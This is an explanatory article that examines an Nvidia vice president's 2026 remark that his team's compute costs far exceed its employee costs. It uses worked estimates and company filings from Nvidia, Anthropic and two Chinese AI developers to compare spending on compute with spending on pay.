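# Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro on compute costs and salaries: the 2026 remark and the cases linked to it

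## What Catanzaro said and what it compares

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told the news site Axios, "For my team, the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the ..." Compute is the industry's word for processing by computer chips. People soon regularly cited his remark in the argument over whether AI saves companies money on labor.

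The only known source for the remark is Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, a short article from 26 April. Axios printed the one sentence without giving an amount for compute or pay, a ratio between them, a team size or a period for the comparison. Full employee costs include salary, benefits, payroll taxes and stock awards, and readers cannot tell how many of these Catanzaro had in mind, or whether the compute went into building AI models or into AI tools that staff use at work.

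Catanzaro's job makes the first of those likely, at least in part. He runs applied research at Nvidia in deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, in which software learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Bryan Catanzaro*, a company biography, he earned a doctorate at Berkeley, did the research that led to cuDNN, a widely used software library, and leads a team that works on problems from video games to chip design. He also helps lead the work on Nemotron, a family of language models that Nvidia lets anyone download. According to Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, more than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron under three vice presidents, including Catanzaro, so 500 is not the size of "my team".

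Axios cited two companies and a forecast alongside the quotation. Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026, and Amos Bar-Joseph, chief executive of the startup Swan AI, had boasted on LinkedIn about the bill from the AI company Anthropic. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on information technology to reach $6.31 trillion in 2026, 13.5% more than in 2025. Axios linked the increase of about $750 billion to AI infrastructure, software and cloud services. The total covers far more than AI. Gartner's table, which appears in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Own AI Costs Now Exceed What It Pays Human Employees*, adds up spending on data centers, devices, software, IT services and communications, including office laptops and phone contracts.

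Of these cases, only Catanzaro's remark compares compute costs with pay. A company that exhausts its AI budget has spent more than it planned, but that may still be a small fraction of its payroll. The article opens with companies that spend more on AI than on salaries, then suggests that human labor may turn out "more cost-efficient after all". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and explaining why requires defining a few terms.

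### What a team buys when it buys compute

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, puts their price at over $30,000 each. A company can buy the chips, rent them, or pay for an AI service that runs on someone else's chips, and all three count as compute. People who rent usually measure use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours. A $30,000 chip that ran continuously for four years would cost about 86 cents per GPU-hour, excluding electricity, cooling, networking and the building.

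Training is the computation that builds a model. In the first stage, a language model predicts each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors. In the later stages, according to ByteByteGo, a newsletter that interviewed Catanzaro, the model learns from selected examples of good answers, then practices on real tasks and receives a reward when it reaches the right outcome.

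Training also includes the many experiments a research team runs before it commits to a final version, and these can easily use more compute than the final run. In a 2026 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, which Turing Post quotes, Catanzaro said that building the model itself usually takes less than a third of the compute that goes into building AI. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data (computer-generated material for the new model to learn from) and other work around the model.

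Inference is the computation that runs a trained model to answer a request. AI companies commonly bill for it by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Customers pay for both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Reasoning models write many intermediate tokens as they work through a problem before answering, so even a short answer can be expensive.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and making a new request at each step. The cost rises faster than the number of steps because the model has to read the record of everything so far with each request. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read 420,000 tokens in total (2,000, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on). Providers often charge less for text the model has recently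 read, which reduces the effect. Turing Post notes that agents' sequences are often ten times as long as the input in an ordinary chat.

Within a research team, training and inference are hard to separate because training itself uses inference. A finished model runs inference when it writes synthetic data for a new one, and the practice attempts in the reward stage are also inference. Nvidia has released 1.2 million of those attempts along with the Nemotron models.

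Catanzaro's team probably pays for both AI tools and computing power for its own experiments. Seventeen days before the Axios article, he told Goldman that the team "uses AI very deeply in our work" and that its main complaint was wanting "higher limits". He then added, "They want more GPUs." The first remark sounds like it refers to researchers repeatedly hitting a cap on an AI tool, and the second to their wanting chips for their own experiments. He may have meant the same thing by both, and the interview doesn't show how the spending is divided.

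### Two measures that can disagree

Catanzaro compared one Nvidia team's total spending on compute with its total employee costs. Dividing the first by the second, over the same period, gives the team's compute-to-pay ratio. By his account, the ratio is well above 1, but he didn't give its value.

Whether AI is cheaper than a person at a given piece of work depends on something else, the cost per completed task. This is everything spent to get one acceptable result, including the failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *r*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then a team needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success, and

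cost per completed task = (*a* + *r*) / *p*

That formula doesn't include the number of tasks, but the compute-to-pay ratio rises with every additional task the team hands to a machine, however cheap each one is. Two hypothetical teams show how much the measures can differ.

The first team has ten researchers who design language models. Each costs $400,000 a year, so employee costs come to $4 million. The team spends $8 million on compute, so its ratio of compute to employee costs is 2. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the compute budget buys 4 million GPU-hours, enough to train 200 trial models at 20,000 GPU-hours each. The compute for one trial costs $40,000.

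That cost has no equivalent in human wages. A recent Nvidia data center chip can do roughly a quadrillion arithmetic operations in a second, which would take a person doing one operation a second about 30 million years. The team did not choose chips over cheaper people, because the researchers decide what to try and the chips do the arithmetic. Firing half the staff would double the ratio of compute costs to salaries without making any trial more expensive.

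The second team has twenty people who summarize insurance claims. Each costs $100,000 a year, or roughly $50 per working hour, so employee costs come to $2 million. The team spends $40,000 on tokens, which is 2% of employee costs, so by this ratio its AI spending is negligible.

But a person on this team takes 12 minutes to summarize a claim, which costs $10. The agent uses $5 of tokens per attempt, and someone spends three minutes checking each attempt, which costs another $2.50. Only half of the attempts are good enough, so an acceptable summary from the agent costs ($5 + $2.50) / 0.5, or $15, which is 50% more than one from the person. The checking makes the ratio especially misleading because the reviewers are already on the payroll, so their time raises the cost per task without changing the ratio.

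If the price of tokens falls until an attempt costs 50 cents, and the team runs ten times as many attempts, it still spends $40,000 on tokens and its ratio is still 2%. An acceptable summary now costs (0.50 + 2.50) / 0.5, or $6, which makes the agent the cheaper worker. The ratio was also 2% when the agent was the more expensive worker, so it doesn't show who does the job for less.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* notes that the quotation doesn't specify whether compute costs more in total or more for an average worker's worth of work. The writer guessed the total, which is surely right, since Catanzaro named a team and its employees and never mentioned a task that either compute or an employee could do. The technology writer Om Malik called the remark true but specific in om.co's *With AI, Headline isn’t the story* (2026). He argues that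 a team researching advanced models is the most obvious place for compute to cost more than payroll, and that most companies use AI for things like customer support and marketing, where the costs are quite different.

### How the remark traveled

Fortune (2026) presented the quotation on 28 April as a sign that AI was costing technology companies more than their staff. A day later, in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*, Shibu (2026) wrote that AI was more expensive than human labor. TechRadar's *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees'* made the same claim, and by 1 May Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* (2026) had linked the remark to Uber's budget and a $113,000-a-month invoice for Anthropic's model Claude. Some outlets went beyond the original remark. Wccftech's headline attributed one team's costs to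 Nvidia as a whole, and IBTimes UK's *'Cost Of Compute Far Beyond Employees'* (2026) said the compute consisted of electricity, hardware and data center resources, a breakdown that Axios had not reported.

As of early December 2026, neither Catanzaro nor Nvidia seems to have corrected or explained any of this. Fortune published a new version of its article on 14 June, *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’* (Rogelberg, 2026), which repeated the April sentence without further comment from either of them. In an interview with ByteByteGo in the summer of 2026, Catanzaro talks about how the team stretches limited resources, and names the variety of practice tasks, rather than data or compute, as the bottleneck for better models. The published interview doesn't mention the April remark or compare compute costs with pay.

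## Nvidia: a research team that trains models

Catanzaro gave no figures, but his remark is plausible given what Nvidia has published about its models and spending. A group that trains language models can easily spend more on compute than on pay, and Nvidia has promised cloud companies billions of dollars a year for this kind of research. The size of the gap depends partly on the price Nvidia puts on its own chips, which Catanzaro didn't mention.

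### What the team does

Nemotron, the family of language models that Catanzaro helps lead, exists mainly to help Nvidia decide which chips to build, he told Nathan Lambert of Interconnects in a January 2026 interview. An Nvidia chip is fast at a limited range of calculations, and its designers have to choose that range before they know what the next generation of models will need. The companies that train the largest models know the most about this, but they limit what they tell Nvidia because their knowledge is "very expensive to derive", Catanzaro said. Nvidia therefore trains its own models to learn what future chips will need to do. It also gives the models away, along with data and training recipes, because it sells more chips when more people build AI.

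Number formats are one example of what Nvidia learns. Developers commonly store each number in a model in 16 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. According to ByteByteGo, most developers train with more bits and shrink the model afterward, while Nvidia did most of the arithmetic for its larger models in 4 bits from the first step. The team tried this because it knew Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would have fast circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. To find out whether using fewer bits makes the trained model worse, researchers have to train models both ways and compare them, which takes a lot of GPU time but hardly any extra people.

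Nvidia sometimes builds a feature before anyone knows how to use it well, and working that out is another job for its researchers. Its chips have been able to skip some of the zeros in a model's arithmetic since the Ampere generation of 2020, but Catanzaro told Lambert that he doesn't think this feature is used enough.

Catanzaro also started Megatron, the software that Nvidia uses to split the training of one model across many GPUs. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of a single GPU, so Megatron gives each chip part of the model or part of the data, and the chips exchange results over fast connections. Catanzaro began the project to prove that Nvidia's hardware could train large transformers, the design behind most language models, after other companies had suggested that it couldn't. Nvidia first released Megatron to the public in 2019. About four Nvidia teams now share the engineering,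 and Lambert said that founders of new language-model startups recommend it to him. Developing such software also uses compute, because engineers can only be sure that it runs well on thousands of GPUs by testing it at that scale.

Catanzaro estimated that about 500 people worked nearly full-time on Nemotron in January 2026. Their work was divided into about twenty areas, ranging from number formats to speech recognition, each with one person in charge. Nvidia invited about 2,000 people to a Nemotron meeting that month, so the number depends on who counts as a contributor. Catanzaro's own team is not the same group and could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

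Catanzaro told Lambert, "We do a lot of expensive experiments", and gave mixing training data and choosing settings as examples. Researchers usually test an idea by itself, training one model with it and another without it. The Nemotron group also runs what he calls integration studies, in which it combines a hundred ideas and checks whether the result beats the previous version. Both kinds of test require training at least one model, and the group has no reason to release most of these models.

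Until about mid-2024, different groups at Nvidia built their own models and datasets with little coordination. With *k* independent efforts, Catanzaro said, the company needed "k times the GPUs". Such duplication raises the compute-to-pay ratio without adding staff. Suppose three 100-person groups each train much the same series of models at $20 million per series, for a total compute cost of $60 million. If the groups merge and train the series once, the compute cost falls to $20 million and payroll doesn't change.

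Nvidia may well have put the savings into more training. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that teams that work together and get more done also get more resources than they would alone. He also said "the fastest model is the smartest model", because a team can train a faster model on more data in the same time. A team that thinks this way won't necessarily spend less when its methods improve.

### How many GPUs cost as much as an employee

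Suppose a GPU rents for $3 an hour and employing a researcher costs $500,000 a year in total. Running one GPU all year, or 8,760 hours, then costs about $26,000. On these assumptions, about 19 GPUs cost as much as one researcher, and about 9,500 GPUs cost as much as 500 researchers.

The break-even point depends on the assumed GPU price and the assumed cost of a researcher. At $2 per GPU-hour it is 29 GPUs per researcher, and at $5 it is 11. If a researcher costs $1 million, which is possible for senior people with stock awards, the break-even point at $3 per GPU-hour is 38 GPUs.

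None of these numbers is large for a group that trains language models. NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in one rack. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting the rack for a year would cost nearly as much as four researchers, and new chips usually rent for more than older ones. A researcher can also reach the break-even without keeping all 19 GPUs busy, because a team that reserves machines for the year pays for them even when they are idle.

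If "far beyond" means that compute costs at least twice as much as pay, a team of 100 would have to use about 3,800 GPUs or more. That is plausible for a group that trains models from scratch, but very unlikely for one that only uses AI tools at work.

### What one training run costs

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in the main stage of training:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

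A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Only the active parameters count, and in the Nemotron 3 models these are a small part of the total. These models contain many small sections, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of the three sizes, has 31.6 billion parameters but uses about 3.2 billion for each token.

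Nvidia trained Nano on 25 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that can do a quadrillion operations per second spends part of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable guess is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, Nano took about 330,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A thousand GPUs would finish the run in two weeks.

The timeline Interconnects published with the interview includes sizes and token counts for two earlier models, so the same calculation can be done for them. The calculation for Ultra, the largest Nemotron 3 model, uses assumed figures of 50 billion active parameters and as many tokens as Nano.

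| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B (February 2024) | 15 billion | 8 trillion | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Nemotron Nano 2, base model (September 2025) | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1 million | $3 million |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 330,000 | $1 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (assumed size and tokens) | 50 billion | 25 trillion | 5.2 million | $16 million |

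These estimates are rough, and they leave out the later stages of training. The 4-bit arithmetic in the larger models could cut the GPU-hours by half or more, though the chips that support it probably rent for more than $3 an hour. Still, the estimates are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and they are small next to pay. At $500,000 each, 500 people cost $250 million a year. The estimate for Nano and Ultra together is about $17 million, or 7% of that.

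Catanzaro says the model itself usually takes less than a third of the compute. If it took exactly a third, the total compute cost here would be about $50 million, a fifth of what 500 people cost. His remark to Axios could still be true. His team may be much smaller than 500 people but use much of the compute, and it also trains models other than these two. "Less than a third" could also mean a twentieth, which would make the total much higher.

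Experiments could easily bring the share down that far. Suppose a researcher trains a model the size of Nano on 1 trillion tokens, a twenty-fifth of the full run, to compare two data mixtures. That takes about 13,000 GPU-hours and costs $40,000. One such trial a month comes to about $480,000 a year, nearly as much as the researcher is paid. Some trials have to be bigger, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens costs about $625,000, more than the researcher's annual pay.

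Generating synthetic data can cost more per token than training on it, and the team throws some of the data away. A model needs only two operations per active parameter to write a token, a third of what training takes, because it isn't adjusting its parameters. But it writes tokens one after another, so the chips spend more of their time fetching parameters from memory. If the chips work at a quarter of their training speed, a model with 50 billion active parameters can write 1 trillion tokens for about $830,000, a third more than it costs to train the same model on that many. If only a quarter of the text is good enough to keep, each trillion usable tokens costs about $3.3 million.

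Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at tasks, seems to cost less than its reputation suggests, at least for a single run. ByteByteGo reports that Nvidia's models are trained on over a million attempts. If each attempt is 20,000 tokens long, a model with 50 billion active parameters would generate 20 billion tokens, and generating and training on them would cost about $30,000. In real runs, chips sit idle for much of the time while the slowest attempts finish or other software checks the answers. Even if this made the run ten times as expensive, it would cost $300,000. Reinforcement learning becomes a large expense when the attempts are far longer, as with agents that work for hours, or when the team repeats the process many times to find out which tasks improve the model most. Catanzaro sees the variety of these tasks as the bottleneck, so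 the team probably runs many such repeats.

If Catanzaro's team really does spend far more on compute than on pay, most of that compute probably goes into trials and discarded data that nobody outside Nvidia sees. The cost of a released model is a poor guide to what the team spends.

### Compute and pay in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia doesn't publish accounts for individual teams, but it does publish its total research and development (R&D) spending and the reasons it changed. In fiscal year 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, R&D spending rose to $18.497 billion from $12.914 billion the year before, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report. Compensation and benefits, including stock awards, grew by 29%, and "compute and infrastructure" grew by 79%. The company didn't give a dollar amount for either.

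If R&D consisted of nothing else, readers could work out both amounts. Let *c* be compute and *p* be pay in fiscal 2025, in billions of dollars. Then

*c* + *p* = 12.914

0.79*c* + 0.29*p* = 5.583

where 5.583 is the total increase. The solution is about 3.7 for compute and 9.2 for pay. After a year of growth at the two rates, compute was $6.6 billion and pay was $11.9 billion, so Nvidia spent nearly twice as much on its R&D staff as on their machines.

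But R&D has other costs, such as materials for prototypes, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If Nvidia had $2 billion of other costs that didn't change, compute and pay must account for the whole increase from a smaller base, and because pay grew by only 29%, compute must be a larger part of that base. Compute would then be $8.7 billion and pay $7.8 billion, which reverses the order. The two are equal when the unchanged costs are about $1.7 billion. Fast growth in other costs has the opposite effect. If those costs doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion, compute was only about $4 billion and pay was $12.5 billion. The annual figures therefore don't establish whether Nvidia spent more on compute or on pay.

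Compute grew much faster in the next two quarters. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, lists R&D spending of $6.321 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, the day Axios published the remark. NVIDIA (2026) reported $7.054 billion for the quarter to 26 July. The last two columns below use the same equations as before and assume that R&D has no other costs.

| Period | R&D a year earlier | R&D | Growth in compute | Growth in pay | Implied compute | Implied pay |
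|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $12.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 79% | 29% | $6.6 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | $4.0 billion | $6.3 billion | 112% | 31% | $2.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | $4.3 billion | $7.1 billion | 127% | 30% | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |

On this assumption, compute had almost caught up with pay by July. If only about $60 million of other costs had stayed the same, compute would be ahead. But some other costs did change. In the April quarter, Nvidia's spending on engineering materials for new products grew by 204%. If those materials had cost $100 million a year earlier, the compute estimate for that quarter would fall from $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion. An item of the same size growing at the same rate in the July quarter would leave pay ahead, at $3.7 billion against $3.0 billion for compute. So we can't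 tell from these reports which was larger across the company.

The change in the compute-to-pay ratio is much clearer than its level. When compute grows by 79% and pay by 29%, the ratio rises by 39% (1.79 divided by 1.29), regardless of its starting level or what else the company bought. In the July quarter, the ratio for R&D as a whole was about 75% higher than a year earlier. Spending has kept growing since then. NVIDIA put total operating expenses, including sales and administration as well as R&D, at $9.2 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 57% more than a year before.

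The comparison also depends heavily on whether pay includes stock. Nvidia reported $1.551 billion in stock awards for R&D staff in the July quarter. If total R&D pay was $3.6 billion, as in the table, then pay without stock was only about $2 billion, and compute was about 1.7 times that. A manager whose budget covers salaries but not stock could truthfully report that compute costs more than employees, while a finance department that counts stock could reach the opposite conclusion for the same team.

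These figures cover all of Nvidia's R&D, including chip designers and software engineers who may never train a language model. If compute and pay are roughly equal across that whole group, a compute-to-pay ratio well above 1 would not be surprising on a team that mainly trains models.

A new accounting standard requires companies to disclose how much of each expense line is employee pay. NVIDIA plans to adopt it in its annual report for fiscal 2028, which covers the year to January 2028. The report will show R&D pay, and subtracting that from total R&D expense will give an upper limit on R&D compute spending.

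### The cloud commitments

Nvidia also rents computers from cloud companies, many of which bought the chips from Nvidia. Its multi-year commitments for this totaled $26 billion in late 2025. They were $30 billion on 26 April 2026, when Nvidia described them as primarily for R&D, and $29 billion on 26 July.

The July figure is more useful because it covers spending much closer to Catanzaro's work than R&D as a whole. Nvidia wrote that the money pays for the cloud infrastructure behind its open models, such as Nemotron, Cosmos (models of the physical world) and GR00T (models for humanoid robots), and behind its software for self-driving vehicles. Of the $29 billion, $3 billion falls due in the remainder of fiscal 2027, $8 billion in fiscal 2028 and $7 billion in fiscal 2029.

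At $500,000 each, the 500 people on Nemotron cost $250 million a year, about 3% of the $8 billion for rented compute in fiscal 2028. If Nemotron uses more than 3% of that compute, renting it will cost more than the team's pay, even without counting machines that Nvidia owns. Nvidia hasn't published how it divides the rented compute. An equal split among the three model families and the vehicle software would give Nemotron $2 billion, eight times the pay of 500 people.

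This is the best public evidence that Catanzaro's remark was accurate, but the number of people working on Nemotron will probably have grown by fiscal 2028. A commitment is also a promise to pay later, and Nvidia noted in April that it may be able to reduce or end some of the capacity. Still, Nvidia was already paying at least some of the money. In April, it expected to pay $6 billion over the rest of fiscal 2027, and three months later only $3 billion of that year's payments remained. Some payments may have moved to later years. If Nvidia paid most of the difference, it spent about $3 billion on cloud services that quarter, which fits the estimate of $3.5 billion for all R&D compute in the same period.

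### What compute costs a company that makes the chips

Most companies can find the price of their compute on an invoice. Nvidia can do that for the machines it rents, but there are at least three defensible prices for the chips it makes and keeps.

The lowest is what a chip costs to make. Accounting rules generally require a company to record equipment it builds for itself at cost and spread that cost over the years of use. NVIDIA's gross margin in the July quarter was 75%, so its goods cost a quarter of their sale price to produce and deliver. If a chip that sells for $30,000 has the company's average margin, it would cost about $7,500, or $1,875 a year over four years.

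Nvidia could instead count the sale it gives up. If a customer would have bought the chip for $30,000, keeping it costs Nvidia $7,500 for production and $22,500 in lost profit. Spread over four years, the $30,000 total is $7,500 a year. This method only makes sense when customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, because using a chip that would otherwise sit in a warehouse loses no sale. Chips were in short supply in 2026, and Nvidia told investors in its July report that it faced supply constraints.

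The third option is to charge a research team what it would pay to rent the same chip elsewhere. At $3 an hour, that is about $26,000 a year. This price includes electricity, cooling, the building and the cloud company's profit, all of which the two lower prices leave out.

The choice matters a great deal. Imagine that 500 people, who cost $250 million a year, keep 20,000 GPUs running.

| Price that Nvidia puts on a GPU | Cost of one GPU for a year | GPUs that cost as much as one employee | Compute-to-pay ratio |
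|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | $1,875 | 267 | 0.15 |
| Forgone sale | $7,500 | 67 | 0.6 |
| Rental at $3 per hour | $26,280 | 19 | 2.1 |

Each row has the same people, chips and experiments. Adding electricity and buildings would raise the two lower ratios and narrow the gap, but the team would still look cheap by one method and expensive by another. Axios didn't report which price Catanzaro had in mind. If his team mostly rents machines, the choice of price hardly matters, because the rent is money that leaves the company. If it mostly uses Nvidia's own, "far beyond" may depend on an internal price that nobody outside the company knows.

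Even the rent is partly offset by Nvidia's profit on the chips. When a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips and rents them back to Nvidia, part of the rent covers the purchase price, which included a profit for Nvidia. If a chip costs $30,000 and is used for four years, the purchase accounts for 86 cents of a $3 hourly rent, and about 64 cents of that is Nvidia's gross profit. If the cloud company bought the chip only because Nvidia had agreed to rent it, Nvidia's net cost is about $2.36 an hour.

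In the spring of 2026 Nvidia began promising certain cloud companies that it would rent capacity on the chips they bought from it, usually for six years. These promises totaled $36 billion in July, on top of the $29 billion for research. A cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers better terms, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers take the capacity or as its own researchers use it. Every GPU-hour the researchers use under these contracts is one that an outside customer might have paid for, so a research manager at Nvidia has good reason to consider compute expensive even when the company makes the chips cheaply.

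The same problem arises with pay, because much of it is in Nvidia's own shares. The company records a stock award at its grant-date value, and employees receive the shares over the following years. In the six months to 26 July 2026, they received 63 million shares that Nvidia had valued at an average of $54.60 each, or $3.4 billion in total. Awards granted in the same six months had an average value of $183.74 per share. At that price, the 63 million shares were worth $11.6 billion. Anyone who values Nvidia's chips at what customers would pay should also value its shares at what investors would pay, which makes the employees look far more expensive too.

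## OpenAI and Anthropic: compute and pay at companies that develop AI

Companies that train language models normally spend more on compute than on staff. Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on employees in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that compute served paying customers, so the fairer comparison with Catanzaro's team counts only research and training. On that basis, three AI developers with usable figures spent between about 1.4 and 3 times as much on compute as on pay, and OpenAI's ratio is probably similar.

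### Anthropic's compute and employee costs

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, 5.8 times the employee costs of $1.711 billion. Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the employee costs, and without them the ratio was 16.

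Counting stock as pay matters less here than in Nvidia's R&D accounts, where it could change which cost was larger. Anthropic spends much more on compute than on pay, with or without stock.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees, and its employee costs cover salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.3 million a year. Without stock, the cost is about $460,000 a year, close to the $500,000 assumed earlier for an Nvidia researcher.

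Compute cost about $7.5 million per employee at an annual rate. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 284 GPUs running all year for each employee, including lawyers and salespeople. Running 19 GPUs all year would cost about as much as a $500,000 employee.

The ratio changed a lot during 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and subtracting the second quarter gives approximate figures for the first quarter.

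| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Employee costs | Compute-to-pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 2.7 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 3.0 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 5.8 |

The ratio nearly doubled between the second and third quarters, but Anthropic's use of compute per employee probably grew less. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than long-term contracts for comparable capacity. If long-term contracts were a third cheaper and Anthropic had used them instead, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion in total and the ratio would have been 4.8.

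Employee costs also fell for an accounting reason. A company spreads the cost of a stock award over the period an employee has to work to earn it, and some of Anthropic's option awards reached the end of that period. The expense for those awards then stopped, even though the employees may still work there. If employee costs had stayed at their second-quarter level, the ratio would have been 5.3.

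Anthropic's compute spending fell sharply relative to its revenue over roughly the same period. The company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, when compute cost three times as much as staff, so a high compute-to-pay ratio doesn't mean that a company is losing money on compute.

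Its net losses are a poor guide to compute costs. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing. But compute and employees together cost $11.6 billion that quarter, well below the $17 billion of revenue, so most of the loss must have come from something else. In the first half of the year, $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash or compute.

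### Research compute and customer compute

Ten times as many customer requests to Claude would require far more compute without requiring more researchers. An AI company can therefore have a high ratio of compute costs to pay simply because its product sells well. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models, so sales don't raise the ratio for Catanzaro's team in this way.

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion, or about $6 billion or more if it included everything that didn't serve customers. Employee costs for the same six months were about $3.1 billion, so R&D compute cost at least 1.4 times as much as the entire staff, and perhaps 1.9 times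 or more.

These ratios are too low for a comparison with a research team, because they divide research compute by all employees' pay. If half of Anthropic's employee costs were for people in R&D, the ratio for that group would be between 2.9 and 3.9. That share is an assumption, and researchers may well receive more than half of the pay, which would bring the ratio closer to the ones based on all employees.

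The research group Epoch AI made a similar breakdown for 2025, before Anthropic had published any accounts. It started from The Information's reports that Anthropic projected $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, which implies $9.7 billion of expenses. The Information also reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. With a gross margin of 40%, the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went to delivering the product, and Epoch AI counts all of this as inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else.

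The method is imprecise because gross margin can include customer support and payment fees as well as inference. Epoch AI also calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because it didn't have the company's accounts. But the total of $6.8 billion for compute fits the later filing. Anthropic reported $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025, and if its compute costs grew at a steady rate from the second quarter of that year to the first quarter of 2026, the total for 2025 was about $6.7 billion.

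Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from other expenses in a $2.9 billion total for Anthropic. According to a later disclosure, Anthropic's employee costs were $489 million in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a year of employee costs would be about $2 billion, and R&D compute would cost roughly twice as much. Even if the whole $2.9 billion was pay, R&D compute cost 1.4 times as much.

Epoch AI had better data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Their situation is also closer to Catanzaro's because they had few paying customers in 2025. Z.ai had only $27 million in revenue in the first half of that year and spent 20 times as much on R&D compute as on inference.

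| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Employee costs | R&D compute divided by employee costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about $2 billion (from one quarter) | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $4.5 billion to $6 billion or more | under $3 billion | $3.1 billion | 1.4 to 1.9 or more |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | 3.0 |
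| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | 2.5 |

The Chinese companies have higher ratios than Anthropic on much smaller budgets, so a company doesn't need Anthropic's scale to spend more on compute than on people. Pay could explain part of the difference. Anthropic's researchers are among the highest-paid employees anywhere, and lower pay raises the ratio even if a company does the same amount of training.

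"Far beyond" would be a reasonable description of a ratio of 3 but an odd one for 1.4. These figures also include staff that a research team doesn't have, such as salespeople and accountants. A team like Catanzaro's, with few people outside research and no need to earn back its costs from customers, could easily have a higher ratio than any of these companies.

Epoch AI's categories don't separate final training runs from the experiments that precede them. Catanzaro's estimate that building the model takes less than a third of the compute gives a rough idea of the split. If it applied to Anthropic's $4.1 billion in 2025, final runs would have cost less than $1.4 billion, and experiments, synthetic data and related work more than $2.7 billion. The second amount alone would exceed the estimated $2 billion for staff. Anthropic may divide its compute quite differently, since it trains larger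 models than Nvidia does and a large final run is expensive.

### How the balance has changed

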